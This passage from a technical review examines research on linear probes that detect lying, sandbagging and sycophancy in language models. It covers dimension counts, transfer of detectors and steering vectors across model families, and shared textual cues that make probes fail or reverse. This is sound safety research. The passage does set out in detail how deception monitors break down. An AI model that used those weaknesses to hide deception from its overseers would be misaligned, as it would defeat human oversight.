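With c = 0.8, each round leaves 60% of the separation, so five rounds bring it below 10%. With c = 0.3, each round leaves 95.4%, and reaching the same threshold takes 49 rounds. The true number of directions is one in both cases, so the difference in the number of rounds reflects the quality of the probes.

Probe quality depends on the model's width. Take a difference-of-means probe fitted to n new examples, half of them lies, and suppose the noise is equally large in every dimension. Then, approximately,

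c = δ / √(δ² + 4d/n)

where d is the width and δ is the distance between the averages in standard deviations. Every extra dimension adds a little error to the estimated direction, so c falls as d grows. It also falls from one round to the next, because δ shrinks. Starting from δ = 2, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%, the separation drops to a tenth after roughly 99d/n rounds. With 10,000 new examples in each round, that is 21 rounds at a width of 2,048 and 51 at a width of 5,120.

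Those are the widths of the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model has a width of 3,584. Boxo and colleagues' counts are about 1% of the width for the 3-billion-parameter model, nearly 3% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek version and 2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. From the smallest model to the largest, width grows 2.5-fold while the count grows about fivefold, so this calculation would explain only part of the rise.

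Other differences between the models could explain the rest. The larger models followed the instruction to deceive more reliably, which gives their probes cleaner labels, and those probes were more accurate before any dimensions were removed. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, a probe performs at chance before anything has been removed, so the erasure count is zero. This probably means that the probe failed, rather than that the model encodes deception in zero dimensions.

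The calculation assumes new examples in every round, but the standard procedure reuses the old ones, which can reverse the effect of sample size. In *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024), representations from the early language model BERT needed more rounds as the dataset grew, and accuracy on held-out examples ended up far below chance. Boxo and colleagues do not report how many examples their probes used, so their counts cannot be corrected for sample size.

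### Stretched coordinates

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that unlimited data would not fix the problem. A small version of their example shows why. Let S and N be independent random numbers, and call a reply a lie whenever S is positive. One model stores the pair (S, N) and another stores (S + N, N). Both pairs contain the same information, since subtracting N from S + N gives S.

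In the first model, the best probe reads S directly. Removing its direction leaves only N, which is unrelated to lying, so the count is one. In the second model, the best probe has to subtract N, so it points along (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves the perpendicular one, (1, 1), along which the activation is proportional to S + 2N. This still has a correlation of 0.45 with S, so a second probe succeeds and the count is two. However, setting the second model's first number to zero would have removed S in one step.

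In practice the inflation can be larger. Jin and colleagues simulated a target made of two numbers, using 4,000 examples and the stopping rule from a published study of video models. The procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs when the coordinates were unmixed, but it ran for 5.75 rounds on average, even with a cap of eight, when they were mixed as in the example above. In another simulation, where only two of eight dimensions mattered, moderate stretching raised the count from two to eight every time.

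Rotating a model's activations doesn't change the erasure count, but stretching or mixing them can, and training doesn't guarantee that two models stretch their activations alike. Jin and colleagues show that the count stays the same if researchers carry one definition of "perpendicular" over from one set of coordinates to the other. This works for two versions of the same activations, but no such conversion is given in advance between a 3-billion- and a 14-billion-parameter model, so the counts of 20 and 100 are not on a common scale.

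### Principal components in Gemma 3

Kumar tested four sizes of Gemma 3, and the results suggest the opposite. Kumar reduced each model's activations to the first k principal components and fitted a probe to those alone. The table gives the AUROC on the factual questions.

| | Gemma 3 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 1,152 | 2,560 | 3,840 | 5,376 |
| 1 component | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
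| 3 components | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 components | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 components | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 20 components | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| Full activation | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

With five components, the probe reaches 0.908 on the smallest model and 0.990 on the largest. Among the values Kumar tried, the probe needs 20 components to pass 0.98 on the 1-billion-parameter model, ten on the 12-billion-parameter model, and five on the other two. The smallest model requires the most components even though its activations have the fewest dimensions. But the order of the other three doesn't follow size, and each model's result comes from a different relative depth. The table is therefore better evidence against the claim that small models encode deception in fewer dimensions than it is for the claim that they use more.

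The first component is the direction in which the activations vary most. It is calculated without the labels, so it may mostly reflect the subject of the question or the style of the reply. The low scores with this component alone show that it isn't the deception direction. Kumar takes them as decisive evidence that deception is not a single direction, but that doesn't follow for lies of one kind. The probe on the full activation also uses a single direction, because it computes just one weighted sum, and it scores at least 0.998 at every size. Kumar's better evidence against a universal direction is that probes trained on one kind of lie often fail on another.

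A second test counts the principal components along which deceptive and honest replies differ more than chance would predict. For each question, Kumar subtracted the activation of the honest reply from that of the deceptive one, then measured how much these differences varied along each component. To simulate chance, Kumar repeated the measurement 1,000 times, each time flipping the signs of randomly chosen differences. A component counted as significant if its variance exceeded 95% of the simulated values. When Kumar pooled the three datasets, no component was significant in any of the four models. In the models with 4 and 27 billion parameters, no component was significant in any single dataset either.

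Kumar concludes that the signal consists of many features too weak to detect individually, but the test may be incapable of giving any other answer. Flipping the sign of a whole difference vector increases the variance if the differences share a consistent direction. Otherwise it barely affects the variance, because the vector keeps its length and stays on the same line. For example, the numbers 2, 3 and 4 have a variance of 0.67, but changing 2 to −2 raises it to 6.9. A strong, consistent deception direction would therefore raise the simulated values above the real one, and the component would fail the test. Kumar's results fit this explanation, since the ratio of the real variance to the chance threshold lies between 0.80 and 1.00 in every case and never exceeds 1. If so, a count of zero at every size is only weak evidence about how any of the models encodes deception.

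Of the same measurements, only the share of variance in the first component of the differences bears on concentration. From the 4-billion-parameter model to the largest, this share falls from 86.7% to 70.7% on role-play and from 79.8% to 61.4% on the belief dataset, which fits the idea that larger models encode deception in more dimensions. On the factual questions, however, it rises from 16.2% to 90.2%. Such large variation between datasets suggests that the share depends mainly on the prompts and the choice of layer.

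### What a gain from a sparse autoencoder implies

DeLeeuw infers a "concentrated signal" from the SAE gains in small models, but this is a less precise claim than that small models encode deception in fewer dimensions. In *SmolLM2-135M Deception Behavioral SAEs*, the best SAE is still about two percentage points worse than the best raw layer. The loss is about the same on nanochat-d32, which is 14 times as large, so on this comparison the small model does not appear to encode deception more compactly.

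The strongest support for the claim comes from another model in the series, Pythia-160M. DeLeeuw's *Pythia-160M Deception Behavioral SAEs* reports 72.2% for the best SAE probe, against 66.0% for the best raw layer. But the best probe uses an SAE whose thresholds never trained, and about 1,500 of that SAE's 3,072 features are active at once, twice the number of dimensions in the model's activations. A probe that draws on so many features is not evidence that deception occupies only a few dimensions.

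The gain of six points may also be partly luck, since DeLeeuw had 211 usable completions and took the best of 36 SAEs. The raw probe did best at the very start of the network and got steadily worse with depth. The model card suggests that the probe was recognising tokens there rather than anything the model had computed about deception, in which case the experiment tested how small models represent words.

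A direct test would rank an SAE's features, fit probes to the best one, two, four and so on, and compare how many features a probe needs at each model size to nearly match one that uses all of them. The model cards don't report this number. The comparison would also be fair only if the SAEs were equally well trained at each size.

### Correct and incorrect answers in 11 models

Cho and colleagues measured dimension more carefully and over a wide range of model sizes, but they studied correctness rather than deception. They gave 11 models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5-14B, questions with prewritten right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The models did not write the answers, so none of them was lying. But a lie detector that compares a statement with what the model represents as true would presumably use similar information.

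They used partial least squares, which resembles principal component analysis but picks the directions that vary most closely with the label. This avoids the main difficulty with Kumar's test and gives a different result. A single direction gave an AUROC of 0.718 for GPT-2, whose best score was 0.758, and 0.927 for Qwen2.5-14B, whose best was 0.951. One dimension therefore captured most of the signal at both ends of the size range.

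Probes on every model did best with two to eight dimensions and worse with more. The best number was three for GPT-2 and two for Qwen2.5-14B, so the smallest model did not need fewer dimensions than the largest. The exact peaks mean little, because scores at neighbouring numbers of dimensions often differ by less than 0.01. The peaks also depend on the amount of data, since extra dimensions make it easier for a probe to fit noise. Cho and colleagues read the decline after the peak as a sign that correctness is not spread over many directions, but with few enough examples some decline would occur either way.

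For five of the models, distributed alignment search also measured how many dimensions affect the prediction. This method looks for k directions such that swapping the activations' values along them, between a correct and an incorrect example, flips the predicted label. Testing values of k from 1 to 32 gives a count based on intervention instead of correlation. The best k was 5 for the smallest GPT-2, 1 for GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), and 3 for Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. The smallest model has the highest count, but five models and one random seed are not enough to establish a trend.

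### Cutting features out of an 82-million-parameter model

If small models encode deception in few dimensions, removing a few features from a very small model should stop it from behaving deceptively. Kapelko (2025) tested this in *Cyclic Ablation* on DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters. Kapelko trained SAEs on the output of two middle layers and looked for features that were much more active on 1,000 false statements than on 1,000 true ones. In each cycle, Kapelko removed up to 50 of these features, then trained the model further on the false statements to see whether the deceptive behaviour would return.

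In all ten cycles, the deception score dropped after the removal and recovered within a few rounds of training, often to a higher level than before. Meanwhile, the model's perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error) rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed through the network and entangled with its other abilities. The compactness claim predicts the opposite for such a small model.

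The experiment doesn't provide strong evidence for that conclusion either. Training on false statements teaches a model to produce them, so the model would probably have recovered whether or not any of the old mechanism survived. Kapelko did not remove random features for comparison, so the damage to performance on ordinary text may have come from the repeated retraining rather than from losing these features in particular. The score divides a feature's highest activity on any false statement by its average activity on true ones, which makes it sensitive to a single unusual sentence. GPT-4 wrote the false statements, so the features may have responded to falsehood or style rather than to anything DistilGPT-2 believed.

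### A measurement that would decide the claim

It would be best to start by applying Cho and colleagues' intervention test to lies at several sizes within one family, such as the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers would choose questions that every model answers correctly and collect a lie and an honest answer to each question from each model. They would then swap the activations' components along k directions between the lying and honest runs and record how often the model switches to the truth. The dimension would be the smallest k that achieves, say, 90% of the effect of swapping the whole activation. Measuring against the whole activation keeps a weaker effect in a small model from being mistaken for a smaller dimension.

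Several checks would guard against the errors described above. If researchers add an artificial one-dimensional signal to each model's activations, they should count one dimension at every width. Exchanging k random directions should have little effect. They would also have to increase the number of training examples until k stopped changing, and test on questions they had not used to find the directions. They would need to count dimensions separately for each kind of lie, because mixing instructed lies, denials of knowledge and sandbagging could itself raise k. If k still rose with parameter count in two or more families, small models would encode deception in fewer dimensions.

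## Carrying a trained detector from one model into another

Cross-model transfer keeps a trained detector unchanged and converts the second model's activations into a form the detector can use, so researchers can apply it without labelled lies from that model. Few researchers have tried this with lies. Nyoma transferred a lie detector between three model families, but the largest model had 3.8 billion parameters. Other researchers have used larger models, but they transferred detectors or steering vectors for related properties, such as truthfulness.

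### Converting a probe and converting a steering vector

Suppose a matrix M and a constant vector c turn model B's activations into approximations of model A's:

h_A ≈ M h_B + c

Model A's probe computes w_A·h_A + b. Substituting the approximation for h_A gives

w_A·(M h_B + c) + b = (Mᵀw_A)·h_B + (w_A·c + b)

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The probe for model B therefore has the weights Mᵀw_A. If A's activations have 4,096 numbers and B's have 2,560, this turns a list of 4,096 weights into one of 2,560. The new constant raises or lowers every score equally, so it has no effect on AUROC, but it does affect where to set a threshold.

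The map runs from B to A even though the probe moves from A to B, because the probe can only read activations in A's form. A steering vector v needs a map in the other direction, h_B ≈ N h_A + e. Adding v to A's activation changes the converted activation by

N(h_A + v) + e − (N h_A + e) = Nv

so the steering vector for model B is Nv.

The two rules can give very different results. Suppose model B stores the same two numbers as model A, except that its second number is ten times as large. In model A, the probe (1, 1) adds the two numbers. The equivalent probe in B is (1, 0.1), which undoes the stretching. If (1, 1) is instead used as a steering vector in A, its equivalent in B is (1, 10), because adding 1 to A's second number corresponds to adding 10 to B's. The cosine between B's two vectors is about 0.2. If B's space were a rotated copy of A's, both rules would give the same vector, because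 exchanging a rotation matrix's rows and columns reverses the rotation.

### Fitting the map

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They ran the models on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text and recorded the activation at the last token of each. Taking one activation per text avoids having to match tokens between models that split text differently. They then chose M and c to minimise

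Σ‖h_A − M h_B − c‖² + α‖M‖²

where the sum runs over all the texts. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, the map could easily fit noise, since predicting a single number in Gemma's activation from Llama's takes 4,096 weights and there are only 12,800 examples. Sadeghi and Becker set α using a further 3,200 texts. None of the texts had labels, so the fitting procedure had no information about which property the map would later carry.

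A rotation is a more restrictive map. The standard way to find the best one is orthogonal Procrustes analysis. Researchers subtract each model's average activation and compute C = Σ h_B h_Aᵀ over the shared texts. They then factor this matrix as C = U S Vᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and S contains the strength of the correspondence along each one. The best rotation from A to B is

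Q = U Vᵀ

Leaving out S removes all stretching. When the models' widths differ, Q also has to drop or leave unused some dimensions.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps in both directions at once, with a penalty if converting an activation to the other model and back changed it. Converting the smaller model's activations to the larger model and back raised the smaller model's prediction error by less than 1% in all three pairs of models. One-way conversion raised the error much more. When the researchers converted activations from Gemma-2-2B and ran them through the later layers of Gemma-2-9B, the error was 39% higher than the larger model's own error, and also higher than the smaller model's. A linear map can therefore preserve nearly everything in the smaller model's activations but still produce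 activations that the larger model cannot use well.

### Comparing activations by their similarity to anchors

Researchers can also avoid fitting a map by using relative representations, a method that Luca Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023. They choose k texts, called anchors, and run both models on them. If a₁ to aₖ are one model's activations on the anchors, the code for any other activation h in that model is

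r(h) = (cos(h, a₁), cos(h, a₂), …, cos(h, aₖ))

Every model's code has k numbers, regardless of the model's width, and the ith number always measures similarity to the same text. A probe trained on one model's codes can therefore score another model's codes directly.

For example, with anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (0.6, 0.8) has the code (0.6, 0.8), which lists its cosines with the two anchors. A 90-degree rotation moves the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the activation to (−0.8, 0.6), but the cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8. Tripling the first axis instead moves the anchors to (3, 0) and (0, 1) and the activation to (1.8, 0.8). The code changes to about (0.91, 0.41), although the model contains the same information.

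Cosines also depend on where the origin is. Adding (10, 0) to the original anchors and activation changes the code to about (0.997, 1.000), which makes its two numbers almost equal. A large component shared by all of a model's activations can therefore hide the differences that a probe needs. Rescaling the codes can make small differences visible again, but this requires data from each model.

### A lie detector carried between three small models

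Nyoma used relative representations to carry a lie detector between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini, and SmolLM2-1.7B, which has a Llama-style design. The models answered questions on 24 facts from geography, science and history, both honestly and in a role-play that called for a false answer. Nyoma recorded activations 65% of the way through each model and compared them with its activations on 48 neutral anchor prompts. Nyoma then standardised the resulting codes for each model, trained a logistic-regression probe on one model's codes, and tested it on the others'.

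In all six pairings, the carried probe separated lies from honest answers, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.98 and a mean of 0.933. A permutation test with 5,000 shuffles gave p < 0.001 for every pairing. Nyoma then changed how the models were induced to lie, using a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one kind of prompt and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.821 when the model family also changed, and 0.873 when it stayed the same. Changing the lie format within a family therefore lowered the AUROC more than changing the family within a format, although the samples are too small to be sure of this difference.

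Testing both formats makes it less likely that the probe responds to one particular prompt, but both prompts describe a game, so the models may still share a cue other than lying. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the 18 tests across formats were significant, first reporting 16 and later all but one.

Prompt length mattered more. The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until the lengths matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Pairings with Phi-3 either failed or gave reversed scores, and the AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

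Nyoma found that the padding affected Phi-3 unusually strongly. The distance between its honest and lying codes rose to 0.35, compared with about 0.10 in the other two models. The original transfer to Phi-3 may have depended on prompt length, or the padding may have disturbed Phi-3 enough to hide a real signal, and the experiment can't show which. Transfer still worked after controlling for length in only one pair of families, Qwen and SmolLM2.

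### What 24 facts can support

With 24 lies and 24 honest answers, an AUROC of 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.04 by the usual formula, so much of the spread between the six pairings could be due to chance. The probe has 48 weights, one per anchor, and about 48 training examples. A linear classifier with that many weights can usually separate the examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so only the scores on other models are informative.

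Those scores come from the same 24 facts. Each fact appears with both an honest answer and a lie, so a probe cannot infer the label from the subject alone. However, the source and target models receive essentially the same pairs of prompts, so a probe that has learned how these particular prompts differ could do well on the target model without being able to recognise lies about new facts. Nyoma did find perfect transfer between subjects within Qwen, but all of the lies in that test came from one role-play template. Training on some facts and testing a second model on others would separate the effect of changing models from the effect of reusing questions.

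Nyoma calls the transfer zero-shot, meaning that the probe had no training examples from the target model. But standardisation does use data from the target. If μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the ith number in the target's codes, the probe computes

w₁(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + w₄₈(r₄₈ − μ₄₈)/σ₄₈

Dividing by the standard deviations can change AUROC because it changes how much weight each anchor gets, whereas subtracting the means only shifts all scores equally. The standard deviations depend partly on how far apart the target model's lies and honest answers are, so the procedure benefits from data that contains both, even without labels. A monitor in use would have to estimate them from mostly honest answers.

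### A direction that detected lies but did not produce them

Nyoma also tested whether the deception direction could change a model's answers. This experiment used only Qwen2.5-1.5B, so it does not directly test steering across families. Nyoma averaged the differences between lying and honest activations at several layers, then added the result while the model answered questions it normally got right.

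Steering removed the correct word from the answers for all eight facts, but the replacements were implausible, such as "Harmony" for Mercury and "Snowfall" for Everest. When Nyoma instead required a specific, plausible false answer, steering succeeded on none of the eight. Moderate steering only made the model unsure. Subtracting the direction while the model was lying also failed to restore the truth in all eight cases.

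Nyoma concludes that the direction can be used to detect the models' deception but not to control it. The invented names suggest another explanation, that the direction partly represents playing a fiction game. However, a direction taken from the bluffing game did no better, so the role-play prompt can't be the only problem. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover reports the opposite result for deception that a model chose itself. One direction both detected the lies and steered the model back to honesty, even when the prompt ordered it to keep lying, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Whether a direction that detects deception can also steer the model may therefore depend on the kind of lie or the model's size.

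### Truthfulness and sentiment in larger models

Sadeghi and Becker's experiment is a better test of the maps themselves. It uses larger models and far more data, and compares probes and steering vectors under the same conditions. However, the models in it never lie. They read prewritten right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions for truthfulness, and positive and negative Yelp reviews for sentiment.

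The table gives the results for truthfulness. For probes, each figure is the carried probe's AUROC minus 0.5, divided by the same quantity for the target model's own probe. For steering, it is the carried vector's effect divided by the effect of the target's own vector. The researchers measured both effects at strengths that disturbed the target's predictions on neutral text equally.

| From → to | Probe, correct rule (Mᵀw) | Probe, rotation | Probe, steering rule | Steering vector |
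|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The probe carried from Llama had an AUROC of about 0.92 on Gemma, compared with 0.968 for Gemma's own probe. The same probe was nearly useless when the researchers converted it with the rule for steering vectors. Someone who used the wrong rule could therefore wrongly conclude that Llama and Gemma represent truthfulness in unrelated ways.

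Truthfulness probes transferred about as well with a rotation as with the more flexible map. Sentiment probes transferred less well with a rotation in the two pairings into Gemma, keeping 57% and 76% of their performance, compared with 86% and 91% under the flexible map. A rotation is therefore often good enough, but it can work for one property and fail for another in the same pair of models.

Across both properties, probes kept 81–91% of their performance and steering vectors 44–93%. Probes did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, partly because of how their performance was measured. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a probe that scores near 1 can lose a good deal of separation with little drop in AUROC. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the distance between the two groups' scores instead, carried probes kept 65–79% and did better than steering in nine comparisons. All 12 comparisons involve the same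 three models, so one unusual model could affect many of them.

The maps explained 48–70% of the variance in the target model's activations on neutral Wikipedia text, but only 13–26% on the TruthfulQA answers used for testing. The probes still worked, which is possible because each probe depends on only one direction in the activations, while the variance figure covers thousands. A map can also fit well overall and lose the direction a probe needs. For the same reason, a map that preserves a direction for truthfulness may not preserve one for lying.

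A steering vector carried over from another model can work in the target model without pointing in the same direction as the target's own vector. When the researchers carried sentiment vectors into Gemma, the carried vectors had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own sentiment vector, yet steered about 70% as strongly. Gemma's own vector detected sentiment poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63, so much of its length probably represents something else. Researchers who compared only the angles between the vectors would have missed that the carried ones worked.

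### Transfer within a family

Mapping between models is easier when they share a tokenizer and much of their training data. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map without running either model on text. Each model has an unembedding vector for every token, which it compares with its final activation to compute how likely that token is to come next. Lee and colleagues matched these vectors for 100,000 tokens in two models and used the resulting map to carry steering vectors between them.

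Vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters changed the behaviour of the 8-billion-parameter model in mostly the same way as its own vectors did. The behaviours included sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. The researchers gave the model two possible answers and measured how likely it was to choose the one that showed the behaviour. This does not show that the vectors could make a model lie in its own words.

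The map's success may also depend on vocabulary. Lee and colleagues found that the tokens closest to a carried vector for short-sighted choices included "simpler" and "immediate". A vector that works by making certain words more likely should carry well between models with the same tokens. A deception vector might not make any particular words more likely, since a lie can use the same vocabulary as an honest answer.

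Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors between models in the Gemma 2 family, using vectors that make a model respond in a particular language. For some languages, the transferred vector worked nearly as well as the target model's own vector, and for others it hardly worked at all. They found a similar split when they transferred sparse-autoencoder features between two sizes of GPT-2. Features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. If deception depends on features for meaning, an average over many features is a poor guide to whether deception features will transfer.

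Researchers may not need a map between models with shared ancestry. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, trained a probe on each attention head to tell whether an answer agreed with a passage the model had been given. They called the probe's accuracy the head's Truth Score, which measures grounding in a text, not lying. They then compared the scores of heads in the same position in different models.

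The scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 between a base model and versions trained further to handle images. The correlation between Vicuna-7B and its descendants was 0.51 to 0.64 even with different datasets for the two models. It was 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B. Further training had barely changed the weights of Vicuna's attention heads, which would explain why the heads kept their roles.

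Choi and colleagues first read the low correlation with Mistral as a sign that independently trained models don't share truthfulness heads, but it could also result from how heads are numbered. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary because the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. There is no reason to expect head 5 in one model to do the same job as head 5 in another, so the correlation could be near zero even if both models had equally good truthfulness heads.

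The researchers also tried rotating Vicuna's probes to match Mistral's as closely as possible. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.31, and they concluded that the two models partly share this ability but represent it in different coordinates. The evidence for this is weak. They fitted the rotation to probes already trained on Mistral's labelled data, so the result doesn't show that Vicuna's probes would work on Mistral without those labels. They also matched attention heads by number, although the numbering is arbitrary, and a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variation. Sadeghi and Becker's label-free maps, which cover the whole residual stream, recovered much more.

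### A classifier that reads word directions

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used words instead of anchor texts as common coordinates to detect unfaithful reasoning, where the written steps do not reflect how a model reached its answer. For each layer, they estimated the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce a given word. They then measured how strongly the activations pointed towards selected words in different layers and at different stages of the reasoning. Because both models have such directions for ordinary English words, the resulting features can have the same meaning in each.

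When researchers applied a classifier trained on features from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-4B unchanged, it kept 81–89% of the balanced accuracy of Qwen3's own classifier. Qwen3's own classifier scored 0.693 or 0.673, depending on how finely the researchers divided the layers, so the transferred classifier scored only about 0.56 to 0.60. The percentages make the transfer look better than it was, because always giving the same answer would score 0.5, which is already 72–74% of the Qwen3 classifier's score.

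Both models also processed the same reasoning texts, most of which other models had written. The classifier may therefore have used properties of the text that any capable model would represent, rather than signs that Llama or Qwen was itself concealing how it reached an answer.

### Interpreting a success or a failure

If researchers fit the map between two models' activations on neutral text, and a probe trained on model A then works in model B, that is good evidence that model B contains the information the probe uses. If the text includes lies and honest answers, the map can learn to line up the two groups, and the test becomes more like refitting the probe on model B.

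A detector can transfer successfully even if the information shared by the two models is not about deception. Sentiment transferred between Sadeghi and Becker's models as well as truthfulness did, so such maps probably preserve many ordinary properties of text. A probe that responds only to an instruction to lie would probably transfer too. Researchers could check for this by sending other probes through the same map, such as one trained to detect role-play in which every answer is true. If that probe separated lies from honest answers as well as the deception probe did, the transfer would not be specific to deception.

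A carried probe can fail because of the map, the choice of layers or a real difference between the models. Training new probes helps to tell these causes apart. If a new probe trained on the converted activations works, the map has preserved the information, but in a different direction from the one the old probe uses. If only a probe trained on model B's original activations works, the map has lost the information. If neither new probe works, the chosen layer may not encode the lies in a form that any linear probe can detect.

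Neither outcome shows whether the two models use the information in the same way when they lie. To test that, researchers would also have to carry over a steering vector and check that it changes whether the second model tells the truth, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did for sycophancy. They should derive the steering vector using the rule for steering rather than reuse the carried probe. They should also read the model's output, because Nyoma's results show that a model that stops giving the right answer may have become incoherent rather than be lying.

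A working detector also needs a threshold for the second model, and Nyoma reports only AUROCs for the carried probes. The formula gives a new constant, w_A·c + b, but any average error in the map shifts every score. The old threshold could then flag nearly all honest answers, even if every lie scored higher than every honest one. Researchers could set a new threshold using only honest replies from the second model, but they would still need examples of its lies to measure how many the detector catches.

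## Whether the result that repeats is about deception or about the test data

Probes refitted on each model reach similar scores across many models, and a few probes keep working when moved to a model they were not trained on. Both results could come from the texts rather than the models. If several models are given the same transcripts with the same labels, and the lies differ from the honest replies in length, format or role-play wording, a probe on any of the models can use that difference. The probes can then give similar results even if the models share no representation of deception.

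### How a shared cue makes probes agree

Suppose each model encodes two numbers for every reply: c for a cue visible in the text, such as whether the prompt sets up a role, and d for deception itself. A probe computes

score = w_c·c + w_d·d

In the training data, c and d are both 1 for lies and both −1 for honest replies. Any positive weights on c and d separate the two groups perfectly, so the data don't determine which number the probe should rely on. Standard fitting penalises large weights, which favours whichever number varies more in the activations. Obvious properties of a text often vary a lot.

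In a second dataset, the cue happens to occur with honest replies, so lies have c = −1 and d = 1, and honest replies have c = 1 and d = −1. Lies score w_d − w_c and honest replies score w_c − w_d. If w_c is larger than w_d, every lie ranks below every honest reply and the AUROC is 0.

Every model that reads the text has access to the cue, so probes on different models can all succeed on the first dataset and all fail on the second. A shared deception feature would also make them all succeed on the first dataset, so that success is weak evidence for either explanation. The failure on the second dataset shows that the probes relied on the cue, but it doesn't show that the models lack a deception feature.

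A probe may be detecting the request for a lie, whatever its wording, rather than the lie itself. Nyoma trained a probe on English lies by Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested it on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The AUROC was 1.000 in every language, even with the honest prompts padded to the length of the lying ones. Vocabulary and length are therefore unlikely explanations, but the prompts still asked for the lies, and a model can recognise such a request in any language it knows. Length may matter in other models, since Nyoma's transfer to Phi-3 collapsed when the prompts had equal lengths. Kumar's probes flagged failed lies as readily as successful ones, which also suggests that they detect the request rather than the lie.

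Results from Al Zami and colleagues show that a direction need not be built from deceptive roles to detect deception. Besides their deceptive roles, they used five sycophantic roles and five that resist sycophancy, none of them written as deceivers. On Llama, excluding denials of hazardous knowledge, the direction between these two groups transferred across datasets with an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.917 for the direction built to capture deception. Some overlap is unsurprising, since sycophants do say false things to please people.

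### Five small models reading a larger model's lies

An informal test from 2026 shows that failures can replicate across model families as consistently as successes. It used three datasets that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released with their Llama-3.3-70B results. The role-playing set has 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues, the insider-trading set 80 and 91, and the sandbagging set 512 and 420. The researcher first reproduced the nine published AUROCs exactly from the released scores. The researcher then ran the transcripts through Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion.

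For each model and dataset, the researcher trained a logistic-regression probe on the average activation over the reply. All the probes used a layer 27.5% of the way through the network, the same relative depth as in the original study. On held-out examples from the training dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. On the other two datasets, AUROC averaged 0.468 over all 30 tests.

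That average combines two different results. Probes trained on role-play ranked sandbagging backwards in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273 and standard errors of at most 0.016. The other 25 tests average about 0.52, so most of them show little transfer in either direction. Reversing the five backward probes' scores would raise their AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a monitor's operator would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to reverse them.

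The reversal persisted in larger models. In the Llama series, AUROC within a dataset rose with model size, while the role-play probe's AUROC on sandbagging rose from 0.205 to 0.221 and then fell to 0.157.

The datasets' formats could explain this. The role-playing set contains free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging set contains answers to multiple-choice questions. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 on every model, including the smallest. A 1-billion-parameter model probably can't tell which answers a much larger model got wrong on purpose, so something simpler must separate the two groups of answers. The test did not identify what it was.

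All of the replies came from the 70-billion-parameter model, which limits the conclusions in three ways. The five models' activations reflect how they processed someone else's text, not a decision to deceive. The labels also depend on the larger model's knowledge. A wrong answer counts as sandbagging because that model could have done better, but a small model reading the same answer may be unable to recognize the error. All five models also read the same cues, so the test is closer to one experiment than to five independent replications. Probes trained on each model's own lies might transfer better.

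The reversal also depends on how researchers fit the probe. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a role-play probe on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, using data from the same collection. Their probe scored 0.606 on sandbagging, a weakly correct ranking, whereas the probe in the informal test scored 0.157, a backward ranking. They used layer 15 of 32 instead of a layer near 9, and they also rescaled the activations.

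The informal test also reused the original 70B probe by keeping only as many of its weights as a smaller model could take. The shortened probes' average AUROCs were between 0.453 and 0.489. This failure is almost no evidence about transfer, because the test used no map between the models.

### How much the wording gives away

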